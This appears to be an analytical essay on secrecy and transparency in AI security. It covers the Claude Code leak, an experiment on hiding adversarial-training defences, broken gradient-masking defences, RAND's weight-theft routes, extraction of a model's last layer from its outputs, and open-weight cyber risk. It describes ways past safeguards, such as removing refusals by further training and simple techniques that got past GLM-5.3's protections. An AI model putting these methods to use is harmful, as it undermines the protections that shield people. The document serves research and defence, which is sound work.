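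OWASP's recommendation to enforce rules outside the model is easiest to follow when the rule is exact, like a spending limit. An instruction to be careful with a distressed user is harder to enforce this way because it needs judgement, and many developers will keep using the prompt for such instructions. Code outside the model can also fail, as it did in Claude Code, where Adversa found a flaw in the code that enforced the deny rules. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* quotes Adversa as saying that in its tests the model independently refused some obviously malicious commands. A developer is better off with both kinds of protection, provided that neither depends on staying hidden.

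### Who acted first

Researchers appear to have used the leaked Claude Code source before attackers did. MITRE's *Anthropic Claude Code & Agent SDK OS Command Injection via promptEditor.ts* (2026), the public vulnerability catalogue's entry for the file-name flaw, shows that the flaw's catalogue number was reserved on the evening of 31 March, which supports Phoenix's claim to have reported its flaws within hours of the leak. Neither Phoenix nor Adversa mentions an attack that used any of the four flaws, though a successful one might have gone unnoticed.

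Attackers then had a few days in which they could have learned of the flaws and used them. The catalogue published both the file-name flaw and the lookup flaw on 6 April. That was nine days before the closest fix for the file-name flaw in Anthropic's notes, and four days before the probable fix for the lookup flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-35020* (2026) rates the lookup flaw 8.6 out of 10 for severity. Phoenix had given Anthropic six days, far less than the 90 that Anthropic was then allowing the maintainers of other people's software. But Anthropic had already closed two of the three reports without promising a fix, so Phoenix had little reason to wait on those. Under the rule for ordering fixes in the previous section, publication was a reason to give all three higher priority.

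Reporters had the new instruction a day before Grok's worst replies, and xAI left it in place until afterwards. Publication gave the company a warning but did not oblige it to respond. Even a quick response might not have prevented the replies if the private upstream code was the main cause.

The two disclosures also differ in how long they stay useful. Anthropic's release notes list 17 versions of Claude Code between 1 and 18 April, so the leaked copy was soon out of date. On 17 April Anthropic replaced the JavaScript in the package with a compiled program, which is generally harder to read, and gave no reason for the change. Researchers can see new instructions in xAI's repository as the company adds them, as long as xAI keeps the public copy up to date with the one Grok receives.

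## An experiment on whether hiding a model's defences helps

Cases like the Claude Code leak cannot show how much difference secrecy would have made, because nobody can rerun the leak with the source map left out. Researchers can make that comparison in an experiment if the secret is small enough. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025; short version presented at the autonomous agents conference AAMAS in 2026), Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum studied the effect of hiding whether an image classifier (a model that names what a picture shows) has been defended against a certain kind of attack. They conclude that owners can benefit from hiding this. Their figures support that, but the benefit is tiny. An owner can also keep all of it while telling attackers a good deal.

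### Adversarial examples and surrogate models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. An attacker might alter an indecent picture so that a filter lets it through. Computers store each pixel's colour as numbers from 0 to 255, and the attacks in this study could change each number by at most 8 in one set of pictures and 4 in the other. People usually can't see changes that small.

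An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to make a wrong answer more likely. The attacker changes the picture a little in that direction, recalculates the gradient, and repeats until the model gets the picture wrong.

Without the weights, the attacker can do the same work on a surrogate model, a stand-in whose weights they have, and then send the finished picture to the target. This often succeeds because models trained for the same task tend to share weaknesses, though it works less well than an attack that uses the target's own weights.

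The main defence is adversarial training, in which the developer makes adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. A model trained this way relies on different features of a picture than an ordinary model does, so an example prepared on an ordinary stand-in may not fool it. An attacker would therefore want to know whether the target is defended before choosing a stand-in.

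### Matching the stand-in to the target

Fenaux and colleagues ran nine published attacks against 181 public image classifiers. Some classify images from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, and the others classify images from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand categories. The models included ordinary public ones and ones from RobustBench, a public ranking of models built to resist adversarial examples. A model counted as defended if its developers had built it to resist these attacks, even if the defence worked poorly. The short version of the paper lists 92 undefended and 89 defended models, but the full paper lists 71 defended models for CIFAR-10 and 21 for ImageNet, a total of 92. The two totals may be swapped in the short version.

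The researchers used the worst, median and best defended models as stand-ins, ranked by how well they withstood a standard attack with full access to the weights. In a further test on CIFAR-10, they found no reliable link between a stand-in's robustness and how well its adversarial examples fooled other defended models. An attacker benefits from knowing that a model is defended, even without knowing which defence it uses.

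The table shows the share of pictures that the targets got wrong, averaged over the nine attacks, including mistakes they would have made without an attack.

| Target | No attack | Undefended stand-in | Defended stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 6.0% | 77.4% | 25.3% |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.3% | 14.8% | 20.4% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.2% | 57.4% | 31.3% |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.3% | 30.0% | 32.3% |

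In all four rows, the attacker does better with a stand-in that matches the target. The averages understate this advantage for defended targets because they include some weak attacks. With VNI-FGSM, the strongest attack on defended models, an undefended stand-in raised the target's error rate on CIFAR-10 by 3.4 percentage points, while the median defended stand-in raised it by 17.2.

Most earlier tests had used only undefended stand-in models, which made defences look better than they were. Fenaux and colleagues calculate that, compared with an attacker limited to undefended stand-ins, one who can choose both the attack and the stand-in causes 3.73 times as many extra errors on CIFAR-10 and 2.15 times as many on ImageNet.

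Another experiment partly contradicts the matching result. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained defended versions of 36 model designs and compared a selection of them with ordinary versions. Defended stand-ins worked better against every kind of target. They cut the accuracy of defended targets to 13 per cent, while ordinary stand-ins cut it to 48 per cent. For undefended targets, the figures were 27 and 33 per cent. If that held generally, attackers would always use a defended stand-in and gain nothing from learning about the target.

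The two studies used different attacks, and Awad and colleagues let each colour value change by up to 16, four times the limit that Fenaux and colleagues set for ImageNet. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that changes of that size can spoil a picture enough to confuse many models, whether or not they share a weakness. That may explain part of the disagreement.

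### The choice as a game

Fenaux and colleagues treat the situation as a game between an owner, who runs either a defended or an undefended model, and an attacker, who picks a stand-in. Whatever one side gains, the other loses. In one version, a Nash game, each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. In the other, a Stackelberg game, the attacker sees the owner's choice before picking a stand-in. The difference in the attacker's success between the two versions is how much disclosure helps the attacker.

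An example with invented success rates shows where a cost can come from.

| | Attacker uses a defended stand-in | Attacker uses an undefended stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Owner runs the defended model | 40% | 20% |
| Owner runs the undefended model | 30% | 80% |

If the owner has to disclose which model is running, the attacker will choose the attack that suits it. That attack succeeds 40 per cent of the time against the defended model and 80 per cent against the undefended one, so the owner runs the defended model.

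Secrecy helps only if the owner is also unpredictable. If the owner always runs the defended model, a sensible attacker will guess this and still succeed 40 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that the owner runs the defended model with probability p. The attacker then succeeds at a rate of 40p + 30(1 − p), or 30 + 10p, per cent with a defended stand-in, and 20p + 80(1 − p), or 80 − 60p, per cent with an undefended one. The attacker will use whichever stand-in gives the higher rate, so the owner does best where the two rates are equal, at p = 5/7. The attacker then succeeds about 37.1 per cent of the time with either stand-in, nearly three percentage points less than without secrecy.

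The measured benefit of secrecy is much smaller. Fenaux and colleagues solved both games for each attack on each image dataset, using the median defended stand-in. Disclosure helped the attacker in 11 of the 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 percentage points. In the other seven, one side had a best choice that did not depend on what the other side did, so secrecy had no benefit.

A real attacker would also pick the most effective attack. In that version of the game, disclosure did not reduce the owner's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and reduced it by 0.18 percentage points on ImageNet, or about nine of the 5,000 pictures tested. To gain those 0.18 points through secrecy, the owner would have to run the undefended model about 12 per cent of the time.

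An owner may have reason to run the undefended model. On ImageNet, it makes about four fewer mistakes per hundred pictures than the defended model when nobody is attacking. VNI-FGSM with the median defended stand-in adds 10.6 percentage points of errors to the undefended model and 8.1 to the defended one, so the undefended model still finishes with fewer errors. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists the loss of ordinary accuracy among the lasting drawbacks of adversarial training.

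The owner is right to care about all mistakes, whatever their cause. But if the game counted only the errors that the attack adds, then according to the published figures, the owner should always run the defended model against an attacker free to choose among the nine attacks. Disclosure would then do the owner no harm on either collection. Secrecy therefore helps in this version of the game, which counts every mistake, because the defence reduces accuracy. If a defence didn't reduce accuracy, the owner might gain nothing from secrecy.

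### Publishing the probabilities

Suppose the owner in the invented game picks the model at random each time, and announces that the defended model has a five in seven chance of answering. The announcement doesn't help the attacker, because both stand-ins still succeed 37.1 per cent of the time. The owner only has to hide which model is picked each time.

| What the owner does | What the attacker knows | Attacker's success |
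|---|---|---|
| Always runs the defended model | Which model will answer | 40% |
| Draws at random, five times in seven for the defended model | The probabilities | 37.1% |
| Draws at random, five times in seven for the defended model | The probabilities and the result of each draw | 51.4% |

In the last row, the draws leak, so the attacker can match the stand-in to the model every time and succeeds at a rate of 5/7 × 40 + 2/7 × 80, or 51.4 per cent. The owner would do better to always run the defended model openly, so drawing at random makes sense only if the draws will stay secret.

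Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, explains that in every two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who announces the best set of probabilities in advance neither gains nor loses by it. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, it does no harm to announce that you will play each option with a one-in-three chance, though it would be a mistake to announce "rock".

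Fenaux and colleagues rule out this kind of announcement, stating that the owner in their second game can commit only to a single choice, defended or undefended. Their cost of transparency is therefore what the owner loses by telling the attacker which model will answer. That loss would be zero in all 18 cases if the owner could publish probabilities instead. Their result applies to an owner who runs one model and says which kind it is. It does not show that an owner must hide the policy for choosing between models, although they draw the broader conclusion that transparency in AI "can be at odds with security".

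Police at Los Angeles airport use the same idea. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called ARMOR that schedules their road checkpoints and dog patrols at random. Its designers assumed that attackers would watch long enough to learn how often the police cover each place. The plan is meant to work anyway, as long as attackers don't know where the checkpoints and patrols will be on a given day.

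A random draw resembles the key in Kerckhoffs's principle. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) say that a defence may depend on a secret that the owner can easily replace and an attacker cannot extract by querying the system. They accept fresh randomness as such a secret, provided the attacker is assumed to know the probabilities.

Choosing a model permanently would probably fail their test. On CIFAR-10, undefended targets got nearly eight in ten pictures wrong when the attacker had prepared the pictures on an undefended stand-in, while defended targets got between one and two in ten wrong. An attacker could usually tell which kind of model was answering by sending ten of these pictures as a trial. The attackers in Fenaux and colleagues' study could not send trial pictures, but anyone with an account on a public service can.

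Making a new draw for every picture prevents this but lets the attacker try again. In the invented game, a picture that fools only the undefended model has a two in seven chance of reaching it on each attempt. Over five attempts, it has about an 81 per cent chance of getting through at least once. The method therefore suits a system that gives an attacker only one attempt or detects repeated submissions. The draw is a much weaker secret than a proper key, since it has only two possible values and the attacker can often guess right.

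Random choice also helps only if the models have different weaknesses. If the owner in the example replaced the undefended model with a second defended one that attacks prepared on the same stand-in fool 40 per cent of the time, switching between the two would not help. Wang and colleagues tested this risk with purifiers, defences that clean up a picture before it reaches the classifier. Attacks prepared on one public purifier succeeded against other purifiers 80.4 per cent of the time on average, though all the purifiers fed the same classifier, which probably made the attacks easier. They warn that switching at random among similar defences may fail, and add that attackers can use a public defence as a stand-in for a private one of the same type, so a company that uses a well-known method gains little from hiding its own copy.

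### Defences that only appeared strong

Fenaux and colleagues measured how often attacks succeed, which is only part of what disclosure changes. In Anderson's symmetry model, openness speeds up both attackers and defenders, but the models in this experiment stayed the same throughout, so it didn't measure any benefit from outsiders finding flaws or developers repairing them. The experiment also tested the disclosure of only a single fact. Attackers with a model's weights do much better than attackers with a stand-in, so the small loss of security measured here is no evidence that publishing weights is safe.

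Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) show the kind of flaw that outsiders can find. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, they examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. The developers of all nine claimed that their defence would hold against an attacker with full access to the model. The researchers found that seven worked largely by spoiling the gradient that attackers follow, so the usual way of searching for adversarial examples failed even though the examples still existed. They got past six of the seven defences completely and one partly.

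One of these defences, thermometer encoding, turned each colour value into a row of ones and zeros. A small change in colour either flips a digit or does nothing, so this step blocks the gradient. In its developers' tests, a model that combined the encoding with adversarial training correctly classified 80 per cent of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures. Athalye and colleagues replaced the abrupt step with a smooth approximation when they calculated the gradient, and accuracy fell to 30 per cent. Adversarial training alone kept accuracy at about 50 per cent, so adding the encoding had made the model weaker.

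Another defence resized each picture at random and padded its edges before classifying it. Its developers had dismissed an attack on all the possible random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over a sample of random choices and reduced accuracy from 32.8 per cent to zero. They counted an attack as successful only if the picture fooled the model ten times out of ten. The random choices gave no protection because one altered picture worked with nearly all of them. Wang and colleagues found the same problem with similar purifiers.

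Four of the seven defences had no complete public code, but Athalye and colleagues rebuilt them and published their versions. If a company had used one of these defences and kept the design secret, its own tests would have kept showing that the defence was strong. An attacker who worked out the design could have broken the defence, and the company would have had no warning.

This and similar failures led researchers to test defences against informed attackers. Carlini and colleagues (2019) advise developers to apply Kerckhoffs's principle to their tests and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The tester should then design an adaptive attack, which is one built for that particular defence after it is finished. A defence that survives an informed attacker should also survive an ignorant one, but the reverse does not follow. Researchers have since continued to find that defences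 fail once attackers adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) found this for all 12 language-model defences they tested. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports the same for several defences meant to protect private training data.

The advice concerns testing, so an owner can follow it and still hide some details from real attackers later. The defended models that Fenaux and colleagues used were already public, and RobustBench ranks such models by attacking them with full access to their weights. Secrecy therefore saved 0.18 points on ImageNet for defences that outsiders had already been free to examine. The experiment did not include a defence that only its owner had tested.

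## Model weights that are never released

The security case for secrecy is stronger for a model's weights than for any of its other internals, because nobody can recall or repair a copy on someone else's computer. But withholding weights prevents some researchers from doing their work, and the security benefit may not last long, because other developers now publish models of similar ability within months.

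### What a copy makes possible

A customer of a closed model sends each request to the developer's servers, where programs can block the request, log it for review or stop the answer. The developer can also close the customer's account or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in mid-2026, explains that a developer who releases the weights gives up these options permanently.

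The filters are the easiest safeguard to avoid because they are separate from the weights, so whoever runs a copy can leave them out. The developer trains the model itself to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can train it further, and AISI warns that this often reverses the refusals easily.

| After a leak | Source code of an online service | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Can an outsider use the copy without the owner's servers? | Sometimes, but without the owner's data and customers | Yes, with enough computing power |
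| Can the owner make the copy less useful to an attacker? | Yes, by repairing the live service | No |
| Can the owner see what people do with the copy? | Only when they attack the live service | No |

A thief also avoids the cost of training the model, which is most of the expense. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American non-profit research organisation RAND (2024). The study also cites an estimate of half a cent or less per 750 words or so for running a finished model.

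When nobody knows how much harm a model could do, its developer has a good reason to delay publishing the weights, because publication can't be reversed. An embargo on details of a software flaw normally ends with a patch, but no patch will make a dangerous model's weights safe to release. In the meantime, defenders can at most repair whatever the model might attack.

GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, can be run without the developer's controls. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model can build complete cyber exploits on its own. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time but never succeeded against the safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and his colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and designed the comparison.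 But AISI, which sells no models, also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of two earlier open-weight models. When one of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, refused a task, the testers usually only had to ask again.

These results partly reflect how little effort the developers put into refusals. Zhipu could have trained its model to refuse more firmly, but users could then have removed the refusals with further training.

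### RAND's security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 who worked at leading AI companies, about how someone might steal model weights. They identified 38 methods in nine categories and found evidence that attackers had already used the vast majority of them against other targets.

| Category | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Use a flaw that the company has not patched |
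| Compromising credentials | 4 | Trick an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining the access controls | 4 | Hide a back door in a login product |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Find a second, less secure copy of the weights |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Rebuild the model from its answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Pick up signals that leak from the equipment |
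| Physical access | 7 | Break in with weapons |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tamper with software the company builds on |
| People | 5 | Bribe an employee, or get a spy hired |

RAND then sorted attackers into five groups by their resources. The groups range from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced state operations, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. The middle group includes hackers, terrorists and disgruntled employees. Each group can do everything the weaker groups can.

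The experts helped to score how likely each group was to succeed with each route against an average technology company, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND used the scores to set the five security levels. A company at level 3 should withstand the third group of attackers, and a company at level 5 should withstand a state that has made the theft a priority. RAND assigned each protective measure to the lowest level whose attackers scored more than 1 on the route the measure blocks. Eight routes scored 1 for the three weaker groups but higher for states, so a company needs to block them only at the top two levels.

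Model weights are easier to protect because they are large. RAND estimates that a leading model takes up terabytes, which makes copying easier to notice and prevent. Suppose the weights fill two terabytes and the company limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold them to one gigabyte an hour. A thief using that connection would need 2,000 hours, or nearly twelve weeks. Size doesn't protect a model's architecture, the plan of how its parts fit together, because an engineer can memorize it. Many employees need to know the architecture, but few need to read the full weights, so RAND recommends interfaces that let staff use the weights without copying them.

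The main disadvantage is that customers expect to reach the model over the internet at any hour, so the company cannot keep it on an isolated machine. RAND also thinks its scores may be too low, because the public hears about only some of the attacks by states, and the most capable intruders usually remain in a system for years before anyone discovers them.

RAND's approach is close to Kerckhoffs's principle. RAND published the attack routes and the recommended defences, assuming that the weights should stay safe even from a thief who has read the study.

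### What outsiders can tell about a company's protection

Outsiders can't tell which attackers a company could stop just from its statement that it keeps its weights secret. VentureBeat's report on RAND's study quotes a developer that works with Microsoft as saying that it offers outsiders its best models through an online interface so that the weights and source code "remain controlled". This describes how customers reach the model, but a thief would use some other route.

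RAND accepts that companies cannot responsibly reveal everything about their defences, but argues that the public has an interest in the outcome and that a single security team's view could have effects far beyond the company. RAND's security levels give companies and governments a common vocabulary. A company could say that it has reached level 3 for a particular model and let an outside assessor confirm it in confidence, without publishing anything about its network. An attacker would learn roughly how hard it would be to steal the weights, but a serious attacker would probably have guessed that anyway.

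In a later report, RAND wrote that most leading developers "might already be implementing" measures close to those at the lower levels. That is a cautious guess, and the lower levels are meant to stop only the weaker attackers. The absence of a known theft is not very reassuring either, because skilled intruders can stay hidden for a long time. RAND counted at least one capable model, and arguably two, whose weights had leaked by early 2024, citing reports about Meta and the French company Mistral.

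The later report also extends the levels to algorithmic insights, the methods that developers discover for training better models. RAND considers these harder to protect than weights because they are spread among many people and documents, and it lists 44 ways to obtain them. A competitor that has the methods doesn't need to steal the weights, though it still has to pay for the training.

### Copying a model through its answers

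Two of RAND's routes rely on the fact that a model's weights affect every answer it gives, even if the weights are perfectly guarded. In model extraction, an attacker calculates some of the weights from the model's outputs. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on another model's answers.

Carlini and his colleagues demonstrated extraction in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). The method depends on how a language model chooses its next word. The model first condenses the text so far into a list of internal numbers. Its last layer then combines those numbers into a score for every word in its vocabulary. Because the vocabulary has many more words than the list has numbers, the scores follow a pattern that an outsider can detect.

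Suppose a tiny model has two internal numbers, *x* and *y*, and gives four words the scores *x*, *y*, *x* + *y* and 2*x* − *y*. An attacker sees only the scores.

| Request | Hidden *x* and *y* | Scores the attacker sees |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 2 |
| Second | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1, −1 |
| Third | 3, 2 | 3, 2, 5, 4 |

The third list is three times the first plus twice the second. Every further list the attacker requests will also be a mixture of the first two, which shows that the model has only two internal numbers. The two lists also contain the weights of the last layer, although the attacker can't tell which coordinates the model uses internally. The same calculation works on a real model with thousands of internal numbers, but it needs more requests. It reveals only the last layer, which isn't enough to run the model.

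The researchers told the affected companies first and waited to publish until those companies had put fixes in place. They also sent advance copies to companies whose models might be vulnerable. They defended publication by arguing that the flaw existed whether or not they reported it and that attackers would probably find it too. Finlayson and colleagues discovered the same flaw at about the same time, which is some evidence that attackers would have found it. Such rediscovery counts against Rescorla's argument for leaving flaws alone.

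The attack requires detailed scores, and it is easier if the customer can raise or lower the scores of chosen words. The companies responded by restricting features of this kind, which protected one layer of the model but made the whole model harder to study. Researchers use the same scores to check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, or how close it came to giving a different answer.

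Distillation does not need such scores because it can work from the model's answers alone. The new model learns to respond in much the same way as the old one without receiving its weights. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), a commentator's newsletter, describes the dispute over this practice. In October Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to distil its Claude models, alleging that the people responsible had sent large volumes of requests to extract the models' reasoning as well as their abilities.

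Anthropic responded by adding "preserved thinking", a feature that restricts users from altering earlier parts of a conversation, and by separating its older and newer models more strongly. The fake tool descriptions in the leaked Claude Code source had a similar purpose. Preserved thinking may also hinder outside testers, who sometimes plant a false answer earlier in a conversation to see whether the model will correct it.

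Outsiders will find the allegation hard to judge because the company making it holds the records of the requests. Heavy use by an ordinary customer could look similar. Anthropic has a commercial reason to stop a cheaper competitor from learning from its models, though it also has a security reason if the copy keeps the original's skills without its safeguards. Zhou writes that people had expected the US government to put Chinese developers on the Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations it names. By mid-October the government had not done so.

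### Research with open weights, and marginal risk

AISI studies the dangers of open weights, but its Model Transparency team also depends on open weights for its research. Outside auditors sometimes need access to weights too, and they can get it under a confidentiality agreement, but open weights let anyone do the research without asking the developer. AISI also notes that a provider cannot change or retire an open model once people have copies. A closed model may be retired a few months after a scientist publishes a finding about it, and then nobody can repeat the experiment.

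Some of this research could reduce the dangers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites work on why a model's guardrails collapse after further training. To develop a safeguard that survives such training, researchers must be able to train the model and see what fails.

CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) quotes Pierre Stock of Mistral, which publishes open-weight models, as saying that companies in regulated industries such as finance can use these models to build their own cybersecurity defences. A bank can run such a model on its own computers without sending customers' data to anyone else.

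In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, weighed these benefits against the dangers. It considered whether to restrict open weights, monitor them and prepare to respond, or simply accept or promote them, and it chose to monitor. NTIA (2024) recommended that the government not restrict the weights of the systems then available, but limited this advice to "at this time" and asked the government to collect evidence and be ready to act on specific risks.

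The recommendation depended on marginal risk, the harm that open weights would add to what people could already do. Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a law firm's summary, contrasts this with the risks of AI in general. As a hypothetical example, suppose criminals succeed in 10 per cent of attempted break-ins with existing tools and 12 per cent with a new open model. Only the extra two percentage points count against releasing the model, because criminals would still succeed in 10 per cent of attempts if the developer kept the weights secret.

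Comparing a new model with the best open model already available is a sensible way to judge one release, but it can go wrong over a series of them. Suppose each developer releases a model that makes attackers 5 per cent more effective than the previous best open model did, and each decides that the difference is too small to matter. After ten releases, attackers are about 63 per cent more effective, although no single decision looked reckless. A government could avoid this by also comparing each release with the models that were available on a fixed date.

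NTIA also acknowledged that the evidence to justify restrictions might appear only after someone had built models with the dangerous abilities. Closed models can provide some warning, however, since they usually acquire an ability before open models do. Anyone who read about Mythos Preview in April 2026 had reason to expect an open model with similar skills before long. Whether monitoring is enough then depends on how much a government can do before the open model arrives.

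### OpenAI's tests before releasing gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. It could not add safeguards after release, so it first tried to find out what the larger model could do if someone removed the existing ones. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists two questions: whether an attacker could train gpt-oss-120b to the level that OpenAI classes as High in biological and chemical risk or in cyber risk, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models.

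*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's staff trained two versions of a model that the company did not release. They trained one on tasks related to creating biological threats and gave it a web browser. They trained the other to write and run code on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

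Both versions performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the High level. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached that level either. Another open model already scored about as well, or nearly as well, on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues accept that gpt-oss may slightly increase open models' abilities in biology, but not substantially.

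The first question is about total danger and the second is about marginal danger, so asking both reduces the problem of many small steps. If a dangerous open model already existed, a release could pass the second test and still fail the first. OpenAI also tested for a capable attacker by using its own training methods, which it calls "field-leading" and which few criminals could match in 2025.

But the result describes what people could do with the model at that time, and the weights will remain available as long as anyone keeps a copy. Someone may find a better way to train the model in 2028, or connect it to tools that did not exist when OpenAI ran its tests. OpenAI also chose the subjects, set the threshold and decided that its own model had passed. A developer could allow for better methods by requiring a wide margin below the threshold, and could have outsiders repeat the tests before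 releasing the weights. Such a margin is less necessary for a closed model, because the developer can correct a testing mistake with an update.

### How many months secrecy buys

If open models soon match a closed one, keeping the closed model's weights secret only delays the danger. Several organisations have estimated the delay. Epoch AI, a research group, compares open and closed models on a general index of ability and collects its findings over time in *Open-weight models*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's estimate for hacking skills. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) reports a general estimate from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* summarises an estimate by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox and a campaigner for open models.

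| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Cyber skills of open models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| NIST, May 2026 | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cyber skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
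| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of the tasks that models complete | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber skills of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures are less precise than they look. Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. Epoch AI's margin of error for the Kimi model runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which is wider than the average gap of 8 points between open and closed models. It is therefore uncertain which of the two models is more capable, and by how many months one trails the other.

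How far GLM-5.2 trails closed models also depends on the type of test. On AISI's 70 short cyber tasks, it matched closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested the models on a simulated attack against a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished level with a model almost seven months older. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has fewer tests of that kind. Neither test included active defenders.

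A model that does well in general may still be poor at hacking. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall in a joint British and American assessment, while the leading US models averaged 76.2 per cent. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. Two months later GLM-5.3 could do this well enough to worry Anthropic, so a reassuring result for one open model is weak evidence about the next.

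Anthropic's own account implies that withholding Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start of about five months. Fasano and colleagues treat GLM-5.3 as similarly capable. Barry's estimate suggests that it may be slightly worse, because CAISI had assessed GLM-5.3 by 17 September, and closed models from six months earlier predate the announcement of Mythos Preview in April. If Barry is right, defenders had a little longer than five months before an equally capable open model appeared, but still months rather than years.

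By early November, maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, as far as the company knew. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. In June, Anthropic had estimated about $2,000 for comparable work by Mythos Preview. The two exercises used different flaws, so the costs are not strictly comparable, but by then this kind of attack no longer required a restricted model.

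Open models may already match closed ones on some tasks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a trial by the Israeli company A Security in November 2026. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws planted in specially built web applications, while GLM-5.3 and the best closed model in the test each found 86 per cent. Each application had 14 flaws, so the difference is one flaw. The company tested models from Google, xAI and OpenAI but none from Anthropic, and Google's entry was from its smaller Flash line. The test therefore doesn't show that open models have caught up with the best closed ones, but it does show that an attacker can do this work well with open weights.

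Some attackers will have to wait longer than the table suggests because they lack the hardware. Tom's Hardware reports that the weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and that Mozilla's configuration for running it lists at least 64 specialised chips. On the index that Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the leader, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 below. Attackers can rent computing power cheaply, though. AISI put the cost of one long simulated attack at about $85 with Claude Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

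When open models soon match a closed one, keeping its weights secret is less valuable but also easier, because the secret matters for less time. Suppose ten groups each have a 2 per cent chance a year of stealing a model's weights. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 64 per cent over five years but only 10 per cent over six months. If an equally dangerous open model appears after six months, a later theft harms the developer's business but adds little to the danger for everyone else. Developers who want secrecy to protect the public therefore need their strongest security in a model's first months, including before they announce it.

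The lag could change. If open developers depend on distilling closed models, better defences against copying would lengthen it. If they mostly make the same discoveries independently, those defences would have little effect. The estimates can't show which is true, because they measure only when each model reached a given score.

### Policy in 2026

The US government has largely kept to NTIA's choice, although models are now far more capable. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary programme in which companies submit their most advanced models for review before release. On 4 August, officials told the companies that the programme would not cover open-weight models. *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, in The Straits Times, reports the exemption for Chinese models, and *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports it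 for American ones. CNN's sources said the exemption applied "at least for now". According to Hess, the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

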